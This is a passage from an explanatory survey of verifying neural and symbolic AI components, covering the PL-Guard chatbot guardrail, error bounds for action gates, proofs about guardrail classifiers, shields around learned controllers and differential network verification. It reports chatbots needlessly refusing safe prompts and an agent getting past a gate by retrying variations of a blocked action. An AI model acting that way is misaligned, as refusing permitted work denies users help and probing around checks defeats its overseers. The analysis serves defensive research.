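Exact inference still requires a correct model of how the atoms are related. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car as an example. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either accelerate or brake but not both. The networks give probabilities of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. If braking and accelerating are alternative outputs of one network, the probability that the car obeys the rules is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. If the program treats them as independent, it is only about 0.497. Rewriting the rules wouldn't change either number, but choosing the wrong model of the atoms would change the decision, because the two numbers fall on opposite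 sides of 0.5.

### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, apply probabilistic rules to a chatbot's answers. PL-Guard, published in August 2026, uses ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. It works in four steps:

1. The chatbot drafts an answer.
2. For each atom, such as "the request asks for help with fraud", a language model reads the request and the draft. PL-Guard takes the probabilities that the model's next word is "True" or "False" and rescales them to add up to 1.
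3. ProbLog calculates the probability of each rule. Some rules describe harmful answers, and others describe needless refusals.
4. If any rule about harm exceeds 0.5, the chatbot must refuse or rewrite its answer. Otherwise, if any rule about needless refusal exceeds 0.5, it must answer helpfully. If neither happens, PL-Guard recommends keeping the draft.

In one example, the chatbot had refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model scored "the response refuses" at 0.867 and "the context is benign" at 0.621. Their product is about 0.54, so PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer.

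Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The chatbot was Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a separate Qwen model judged the final answers.

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts given harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy included in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
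| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help once, compared with 12 times for the language model judge, but it mishandled 36 safe prompts, compared with the judge's 13. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Making the rules more detailed by going from four atoms to 16 reduced the harmful answers from four to one and the needless refusals from 41 to 36, but going to 24 atoms brought no further improvement.

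The scores are not calibrated, so an atom with a score of 0.6 is not necessarily true 60% of the time. On a request for another person's official record, the model gave "the request is harmful" a score of only 0.060, and PL-Guard kept an answer that the benchmark counts as unsafe. Chatterji and colleagues point out that the answer was arguably harmless, since it referred the user to the responsible government office. ProbLog's reasoning was correct, but its result depended on the model's scores.

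### Splitting a rule can change PL-Guard's decision

Because ProbLog calculates probabilities exactly, rewriting the conditions inside a single rule doesn't change that rule's score. But PL-Guard acts on the highest-scoring rule, so moving conditions between rules can matter. Take two independent atoms, b and c, with scores of 0.4 each:

- The single rule "refuse if b or c" scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so PL-Guard intervenes.
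- The two rules "refuse if b" and "refuse if c" score 0.4 each, so it doesn't.

A solver would correctly report that the two versions are equivalent, but a learner that split the rule to make it more readable would still have weakened the guardrail.

PL-Guard could avoid this by acting on the probability that at least one rule applies, which is 0.64 for both versions. Chatterji and colleagues decided against this because a detailed policy contains many rules, and many low scores can add up. For example, ten independent rules with scores of 0.1 give a total probability of about 65%. That total would be correct, and intervening would be reasonable, if the scores were calibrated and the rules were independent, but it may mean very little when the scores are uncalibrated and the rules share atoms.

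Rounding each atom first would also make the two versions agree, since b and c would both count as false, but would lose the evidence that two moderately suspicious signs provide together. Anyone who keeps PL-Guard's method should treat the division into rules as part of the policy and recheck the decisions whenever that division changes.

### How often the decision is wrong

Even when two versions decide alike, it is useful to know how often both are wrong. Let eᵢ be the probability that atom i has the wrong value on a randomly chosen action. If every atom is right, the gate makes the decision that the written rules call for. A wrong decision therefore requires at least one wrong atom, and so

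P(wrong decision) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If the gate misjudges the atoms "destructive" on 0.1% of actions, "temporary" on 2% and "in a system path" on 0.5%, it makes the wrong decision on at most 2.6% of actions, even if the errors aren't independent. With 24 atoms and an error rate of 1% each, the bound is 24%, which is too weak to be much use.

The true rate is often lower, because many errors have no effect. A mistake about "temporary" matters only when the action is destructive and the file is outside the system paths. But an average over all actions can hide a high error rate on destructive ones. If only 2% of actions are destructive, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that the gate misjudges half of them, so it is better to measure errors on destructive actions separately.

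The bound also counts all mistakes equally. H has a lower bound than F (2.1% instead of 2.6%) because it has one fewer atom, but H is the version that allowed the agent to delete a system library. H's bound holds only if the files satisfy its assumption.

All these figures come from test samples, so they apply only to actions that resemble those samples. If a software update introduces a new naming scheme for temporary files, a classifier that was wrong 2% of the time may be wrong 30% of the time. The inequality would still hold with the new error rates, but nobody would have measured them.

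Attackers choose the inputs, so an attacker who finds one file name that fools the classifier can use it every time. The error rate on the attacker's actions can then be 100% even if the average error rate is tiny. An agent with no bad intent can also get past the classifier by trying variations of a blocked action until one is allowed. If each variation has an independent 2% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64%.

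### Formal guarantees for a guardrail classifier

Proofs about the classifier itself could help here, since a proof can cover inputs that no test contains. The first difficulty is defining what to prove. There is no formal definition of a harmful prompt to compare the classifier with, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so it also makes little sense to prove a property for "all prompts close to this one".

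In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define a region inside the network. Their classifiers turn a prompt into a list of numbers x, called activations. A final layer calculates a weighted sum z = w·x + b and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers collected the activations of 10,000 prompts labelled as harmful and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each dimension. They then checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold for "harmful".

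This is easy to calculate because the score always rises with z. The lowest value of z in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If this corner scores above the threshold, so does every point in the box. The check failed every time for three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, whether it used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts.

This result is less informative than it sounds. A box can contain activations that no prompt produces, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a counterexample back into text. They also found that some of the 10,000 prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. Any box around those prompts was bound to fail, and running the classifier on them would have revealed the problem.

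However, the experiment also shows how small tests can mislead. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts in its test set, but its threshold was the lowest score among those same prompts, which guaranteed that result. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, catching 100 out of 100 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 3%.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations. The share of each distribution scoring above the threshold was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Real prompts may be distributed differently, so their shares may differ too.

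Even a successful check would have covered only the final layer, not the much larger network that turns prompts into activations. It would also have covered only kinds of harm that resemble the 10,000 examples, which all concerned toxic language.

### Robustness of networks and rules together

Manginas and colleagues verify the whole path from the input to the rules' output, but for a more limited property. In their driving example, they take an image for which the rules are satisfied with a probability above 0.5, then try to prove that the probability stays above 0.5 if every pixel changes by up to a small amount ε.

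Even with known upper and lower limits for each network output, it is hard to calculate the exact limits on the probability that the rules are satisfied. The lowest and highest probabilities occur when every output is at one of its two limits, so with n outputs there may be 2ⁿ combinations to try. For each combination, a program must add up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy the rules. Manginas and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means that it combines a difficult search with a difficult counting problem at every step.

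The program therefore calculates approximate limits using interval arithmetic. It compiles the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attaches the circuit to the networks, and passes the range of possible pixel values through the combined system. If the lower limit of the result is above 0.5, the proof is valid. If not, the image may still be safe, because the calculated range can be wider than the real one.

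The width of the range that interval arithmetic computes depends on how the circuit is written. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives p + (1 − p) a range of 0.8 to 1.2, although the sum always equals 1. A rewrite that preserves the exact probability can therefore make a robustness proof fail, but it can't make a false robustness claim provable.

On a synthetic task of adding handwritten digits, the approximation only slightly reduced the share of examples proved robust. With five digits, the share was 76.67%, compared with 78.31% when a solver calculated the limits for the rules exactly. The driving test used real dashcam images and two networks with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%.

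| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each proof took about a tenth of a second, but the changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The 0% means only that the method couldn't rule out that such a change would fool the networks. Manginas and colleagues expect networks trained with verification in mind to allow proofs for much larger changes.

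A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the networks' outputs are correct, because the rules compare those outputs with each other and not with the road. If one network misses a red light and the other selects acceleration, the outputs satisfy the rules, and a proof could show that they still do under every small change to the image.

### Comparing several translations of the same text

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, a public service that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Like ActGov and VEPA, the service depends on language models to translate text into a form a solver can use. AWS uses equivalence checks to catch errors in this learned step.

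The service first translates the policy into logical rules, which a person can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion, such as "the visitor is a senior and has $35.40" and "the visitor can't enter the park". A solver checks whether the three translations mean the same thing, even if they are written differently. By default, the service continues only if all three agree. It then approves the answer if the conclusion follows from the policy and the premise.

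In the park example, the chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough for a senior in the low season. The normal senior price is $35.75, so this looks right, and two Claude models accepted it. The solver found that a senior can get in for less. The policy lets visitors buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using them reduces the senior discount, but a senior who buys 15 credits still pays only about $35.34 in total.

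AWS reports a "soundness" of over 99%. An and colleagues don't use the word in its logical sense, as in the theorem about Cedar, but define it as follows:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

They checked 563 answers three times each, which makes 1,689 decisions. The service approved wrong answers 10 times, so its soundness was 99.4%. The same test gives several less impressive figures:

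- Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.
- Of the 558 checks on wrong answers, it approved 1.8%.
- Of the 1,131 checks on correct answers, it approved only 14.9%.

Soundness in this sense rewards caution, since a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, a service that approved everything would score 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is incomplete and report the other figures alongside it. They chose it because their customers want to know how likely a request is to lead to a wrong approval.

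Requiring the three translations to agree reduced the number of wrong answers the service approved from 27, with a single translation, to 10. It also reduced the number of correct answers approved by almost half, from 317 to 169. Translations that agree can still be wrong, because all three models may mistranslate an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and all three rely on the same translated policy.

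No human reviewed the policies in this test. In a case study with an airline's refund policy, several hours of human review raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The case study tested only 62 questions, and the reviewers had already used some of them while revising the policy.

An and colleagues produced most of the wrong answers in the main test mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a "yes", and they say that such changes may not represent the mistakes language models make in practice. The 99.4% was therefore measured on one set of examples and, like any other error rate, may not hold for changed or hostile inputs.

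## Verified rules around a learned policy, and what retraining does to the proof

In many systems a neural network chooses the actions and the rules only limit its choice. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. In that field, a "policy" is the function that picks an action in each state. We call it a "learned policy" to avoid confusion with rule sets.

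Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a proof about the old network may not apply to the new one. A shield avoids this problem by leaving the network out of the proof. It is a symbolic component that checks the learned policy's actions and replaces those it cannot show to be safe.

### How a shield works

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between braking at a rate B and accelerating at a rate A. The shield has four parts:

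1. A model of the environment. Here it consists of the equations that relate the train's position, speed and acceleration.
2. The states from which safety can be maintained. A train moving at speed v needs v²/2B metres to stop, so it is safe as long as at least that much track remains.
3. A check on each action. Braking always passes. Accelerating passes only if the train could still stop in time after accelerating for a full cycle, which means that vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B is no more than the remaining distance.
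4. A fallback. If the learned policy's choice fails the check, the shield brakes.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, A and B are both 1 m/s², and T is one second. The train needs 200 metres to stop. If it accelerates for a second first, it covers 20.5 metres and then needs another 220.5 to stop, for a total of 241. The shield therefore lets the train accelerate with 250 metres left but brakes with 230 metres left.

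A check that looked only one second ahead would have allowed the acceleration at 230 metres, because the train would still have been 209.5 metres from the limit. But the train would then have needed 220.5 metres to stop. LeanGuard can refuse a tool call and leave the world as it was. A moving vehicle can't do nothing, so its shield also needs a fallback that is provably safe.

### Why the proof survives retraining

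The proof is by induction on the control cycles, with the invariant that the remaining distance is at least v²/2B. While the train brakes, its stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the remaining distance, so the invariant still holds. While it accelerates, the invariant holds because the check has already allowed for a full cycle. So if the invariant is true at the start, it stays true, and the train never passes the limit.

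This argument covers every possible sequence of choices and doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whether the network is untrained, retrained, or replaced by an attacker. Feng and colleagues therefore state their main theorem for any agent, whether or not it learns.

Of course, retraining can still ruin the train's performance. A network that always brakes satisfies the invariant and never reaches the station.

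The proof depends on the environment model. If the rails are wet and the brakes slow the train at only 0.8 m/s², a train that accelerates with exactly 241 metres left will need about 276 metres to stop from its new speed but have only 220.5. It overshoots by 55 metres, even though the shield worked as designed. The shield must also receive the correct state. If a sensor reports 250 metres when only 220 remain, the shield allows an acceleration after which the train overshoots by 21 metres. Feng and colleagues state both requirements in the theorem, which applies only if the model covers every real transition and the program correctly maps the real state to the shield's state.

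### Changing the environment model and its proof together

An engineer who learns that the brakes are unreliable could write a new model and prove it safe from scratch. Fulton and Platzer automated this for several common kinds of change in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A *verification-preserving model update* takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and returns a changed model with a script that proves the changed model safe. The proofs are in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine program steps with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks them.

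One of their updates adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjusts the controller's checks and the proof to match. In the train example, a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² means the shield must allow for braking as weak as 0.8 m/s² and acceleration as high as 1.2 m/s². The distance it requires before letting a train at 20 m/s accelerate rises from 241 metres to 301.5 metres.

The new proof covers only trains that start in a state satisfying the *new* model's invariant. A train travelling at 20 m/s with 220 metres left satisfies the old invariant, which required 200 metres, but not the new one, which requires 250. Switching models at that moment would leave the train without a guarantee. Such updates are easier to make before the system runs, which Fulton and Platzer recommend anyway because the updates take time to compute.

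They therefore prepare a set of models in advance. At each step, the learner may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set, and it drops any model that contradicts what it observes. With one model for dry rails and one for wet rails, the train would behave as if the rails were wet until its measured braking contradicted the wet-rail model.

The safety theorem requires one model in the set to be accurate and at least one action to be available at every step. The proof is that observations never contradict the accurate model, so the learner never drops it, and every action the learner takes is safe under that model. If all the models are wrong, the theorem does not guarantee safety.

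In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, this method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. An earlier method based on a single model had 204 more crashes. Fulton and Platzer translated the checks into Python by hand and simulated motion in discrete steps, so the proofs don't cover the software that produced these results.

### Shields that learn about their environment

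Feng and colleagues, including Platzer, replace the finite set of models with unknown quantities. For example, the train's real acceleration may be an unknown linear function of the commanded one. The shield starts with loose bounds on the unknowns and tightens them as measurements arrive, so it can allow more actions.

Because measurements are noisy, each tightening has some chance of producing a false bound. The designer sets a total failure probability ε, and each tightening uses up part of it. The theorem then says that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Two restrictions make this work:

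- A tighter bound may never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. This prevents the problem of the train caught at 220 metres.
- The program that decides which measurements to combine can't see their values beforehand. Otherwise it could pick the ones that happened to give the most permissive bound.

The table shows three of their simulated tasks. In the second, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge at night without falling into the river. The fixed shield is the same shield with its learning turned off.

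| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Crashes in testing without a shield | Reward: no shield | Reward: adaptive shield | Reward: fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| River crossing | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, as the theorem predicts for simulations built to satisfy its assumptions. This result shows that the software works, but not that the models fit real trains or aircraft. The fixed shield reduced the reward, especially for the robot, which wasn't allowed to locate the bridge and so could never cross it. The adaptive shield recovered most or all of the lost reward and added at most 15% to the training time.

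### REVEL: improving the shield during training

A shield can also be too cautious because its fallback is crude. In 2020 Anderson, Verma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, presented REVEL, which improves the shield while the network learns. It combines a network f, a simple symbolic controller g that serves as the fallback, and an invariant φ, which is a set of states that g provably never leaves. In state s, the combined policy is:

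use f(s) if every state that could result lies in φ; otherwise use g(s)

"Could result" refers to a worst-case model of the environment. Starting from a safe but mediocre g, REVEL repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** It trains a network to imitate g and uses this network as f.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves f. Since g and φ stay the same, the proof stays valid.
3. **Project.** REVEL looks for a new symbolic controller that behaves as much like the combined policy as possible but is still provably safe, and computes a new invariant for it.

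The symbolic controller divides the states into regions and applies a linear formula in each. In the projection step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a separate formula to each half. A verifier finds a range of coefficients for which every formula is safe, and REVEL moves the coefficients back into that range after each adjustment.

So only the third step needs a new proof, and that proof is about g, not f. This was essential at the time because the verification tools Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify even one of their networks within half an hour.

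REVEL was tested on ten control tasks. Two methods without worst-case guarantees, one of them designed for safe learning, each violated the safety condition on eight of the ten. On the pendulum task, the safe-learning method averaged 9,906 violations per run. REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four tasks.

Updating the shield can take a lot of computing time. On one driving task, it took about seven hours, while updating the network took about 16 minutes in total. For cruise control, where the safety condition is simple, the shield took less than a minute. Anderson and colleagues built all the worst-case models by hand and kept them fixed during learning. They suggested updating the models as Fulton and Platzer do, but left this to future work.

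### VESPA: verifying the learned policy itself

A shield has to stay in place for as long as the system runs. König, Marton and colleagues do without one in *VESPA* (November 2026). Their learned policy is a decision tree instead of a neural network, and they verify it again after each round of training.

Decision trees make this feasible because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states and prescribes one action. The verifier starts with a box containing all the starting states, cuts it along the tree's boundaries, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats. If a piece can leave the safe region, the proof fails, and VESPA traces that piece back to earlier states and starts half of the next round's training episodes from there. After fine-tuning, the verifier reuses none of the old proof.

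One task is to get a car out of a valley by building up momentum. None of the original trees could be proved to do this within 200 steps from every permitted start. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA proved within five rounds that the retrained tree could do so. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs.

The other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached the full 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. These tasks have only two and four state variables. Like shields, the method also requires the environment's dynamics to be known.

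König and colleagues also showed that testing can miss rare failures. They selected six pole-balancing policies with nearly perfect average rewards and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of finding a failure.

### Reusing parts of a proof about a network

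Neural networks are harder to verify than trees, so discarding the proof after every change wastes more work. *Incremental verification* reuses as much of the old proof as it can. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which the new network has the same architecture as the old one and similar weights.

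Most of the networks in this research use neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear function, which a solver can check easily. The verifier searches through combinations of active and inactive neurons for one that allows a violation, and records the combinations that lead to a contradiction.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses these records after a network has been compressed by rounding its weights or removing neurons. It first reduces each contradiction to its minimal core. In one example, three neurons seemed to be involved, but the contradiction followed from one neuron being inactive, whatever the others did. The solver then checks whether each core is still contradictory in the compressed network. If so, it can skip every combination that contains the core; otherwise, it has to search that part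 again.

The second check is necessary because a contradiction depends on the weights. Rounding a weight from 1.24 to 1.2 could make an impossible combination possible. If the network stays the same and the question only gets narrower, for example by covering fewer inputs, all the old contradictions remain valid. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this to speed up answering a sequence of related questions by a factor of up to 1.9.

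Li and Li tested their method on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits, and report that much of the old proof was reusable and that verification became significantly faster. But reuse can also slow verification. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a method that stores a verified range of values partway through a network. If a later query leads to values within that range, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. On some networks, so few queries matched that storing and comparing the ranges took more time than it saved. Their improved version, which decides when to use the method, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous version.

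The study of these limits used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, which have fewer than a million weights. The chatbot in the PL-Guard experiment had 14 billion. Nothing here suggests that verifiers will soon handle networks of that size, so the practical choice for large language models is still to put verified rules around them.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* compares the old and new networks directly. Suppose the old network multiplies its input x by 1.24, compression rounds this weight to 1.2, and x lies between 0 and 1. If we analyse the networks separately, we find that their outputs lie between 0 and 1.24 and between 0 and 1.2, so we can conclude only that they differ by at most 1.24. But both networks receive the same x, so their outputs differ by 0.04x, which is at most 0.04.

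*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) carries such differences through a network layer by layer. If a layer multiplies a value u in the old network by w₁ and the corresponding value u′ in the new one by w₂, then

w₁u − w₂u′ = w₁(u − u′) + (w₁ − w₂)u′

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by the weight, and the second is the difference this layer adds. If the next weights are 3 and 2.9, the outputs differ by at most 3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.24. Separate analysis would give a bound of 3.72.

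Tracking the difference between two networks has the clearest advantage over analyzing them separately when the networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a small example in which separate analysis can't show that two copies of a network agree, while tracking the difference gives exactly zero. The advantage shrinks as the networks' weights move apart. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) applies the same idea to a network and a version that replaces its neurons with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data.

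The 2024 paper's tool, VeryDiff, compared networks with versions that had some neurons removed and, in some cases, had been trained further. The table shows how many equivalence problems were proved by VeryDiff and by α,β-CROWN, the best general-purpose verifier.

| Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
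| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 times (possibly exaggerated) |
| Particle physics | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

In the first two rows, "equivalent" means the two networks' outputs differ by at most a fixed ε on a given region of inputs. This is weaker than equivalence between rule sets, but it can be enough to transfer a safety proof. Suppose the old network provably never commands an acceleration above 0.8 m/s² in some region, and the limit is 1 m/s². If the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most 0.1 in that region, it never exceeds 0.9 there, so nobody needs to verify it separately.

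Unlike narrowing, this kind of result weakens with repetition. Progent's hundredth narrowing was still inside the first policy, but three fine-tunings that each change the output by up to 0.1 could bring the command to 1.1. Each new network therefore has to stay close to the network with the original proof, not just the one before it.

Small differences in output also don't guarantee the same decision. If the old network scores "brake" at 0.51 and "accelerate" at 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each score can reverse the choice. VeryDiff was slower with differential verification when it had to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. For the particle physics networks, the paper instead requires agreement only where the old network is sufficiently confident. This is easier to prove on large regions, but it is of little use for safety if the old network was unsure in the dangerous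 cases.

### Contracts between learned and symbolic parts

Many systems need a network and a shield to work together. Suppose the train has no position sensor, and a network estimates the remaining distance from a camera image. A *contract* divides the safety claim into two obligations:

- The network's estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 10 metres.
- If the first obligation holds, the train never passes the limit.

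To meet the second, the shield subtracts 10 metres from every estimate before its check. At 20 m/s, it allows acceleration only if the estimate is at least 251 metres. The true distance is then at least 241 metres, and the earlier proof applies. The shield's proof uses nothing about the network except the number 10.

| Change | Recheck the network's accuracy? | Recheck the shield's proof? |
|---|---|---|
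| Retrain the network | Yes | No |
| Fit weaker brakes | No | Yes |
| Move the train to a foggier line | Yes | No |
| Raise the error allowance to 15 metres | Only if the network has not already met the new limit | Yes, unless the proof treats the allowance as a variable |

Differential verification can save work on the first row. If the old network's error was provably at most 7 metres and the new network's estimates differ from the old ones by at most 2 metres, the new error is at most 9 metres, and the contract still holds.

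*Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on the automated design of hardware and software for AI, gives a theorem that a reused proof remains valid if nothing it depends on has changed, the record of dependencies is complete, and no proof depends on itself.

The shield's proof can depend on the network's speed, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the retrained network is more accurate but takes two seconds to process an image instead of one. The first obligation still holds and the shield is unchanged, but the shield's proof assumed a decision at least every second. At two seconds, the train needs 284 metres instead of 241, so the contract should have included the time limit.

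The proofs can just as easily be circular. The network may be accurate only below 30 m/s, while the shield relies on the network's estimates to keep the train below that speed. Each proof then assumes the other's conclusion. One can usually fix this by arguing one decision at a time. If the speed is below 30 m/s now, the estimate is accurate now, so the shield keeps the speed below 30 m/s until the next decision.

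Proving that the network meets its obligation is harder. It would require a formal description of how the distance to a signal determines the pixels in an image, and usually nobody has one. Developers can then only measure the network's error, as they do for learned atoms. If the error exceeds 10 metres on one image in 100,000, a train that processes one image per second will encounter such an error about every 28 hours. Most of these errors would be harmless because the train would be far from the limit, but the combined claim about the network and the shield is still statistical, even though the shield's part is proved.

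### How the field classifies these assurances

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, August 2026) proposes describing systems that combine learning and symbolic reasoning along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurances dimension runs from networks trained without any requirements to networks whose architecture guarantees that requirements are met. In between are networks trained with requirements as constraints, and networks with "shield layers" that give forbidden outputs zero probability. Developers can also verify a network after training.

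The scale doesn't cover what happens when the network changes, which the last column of the table adds.

| Kind of assurance | Example | What retraining reopens |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements in training | An ordinary network that developers test afterwards | All the tests |
| Soft constraint in training | A penalty for breaking a rule | All the tests, because a penalty does not rule out violations |
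| Shield layer | A language model that can produce only grammatical code | Nothing, if the layer and its rules stay the same |
| Verification after training | A proof about one particular network | The proof, apart from any reusable parts |
| Verified by design | A network whose structure enforces a physical symmetry | Nothing, if the architecture stays the same |

For a system that developers retrain every week, this column may matter more than the position on the scale. A shield layer is only in the middle of the scale, but it survives retraining just as well as an assurance by design. Verification after training may establish a stronger property but have to be repeated every week.

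The scale also doesn't measure how well an assurance's assumptions match reality. Chiatti and colleagues point out that even assurances by design fail if the assumed structure is wrong, for instance if a network conserves a quantity that the real system loses through friction. They describe their treatment as purely qualitative and say that practical use will require formal definitions and metrics.
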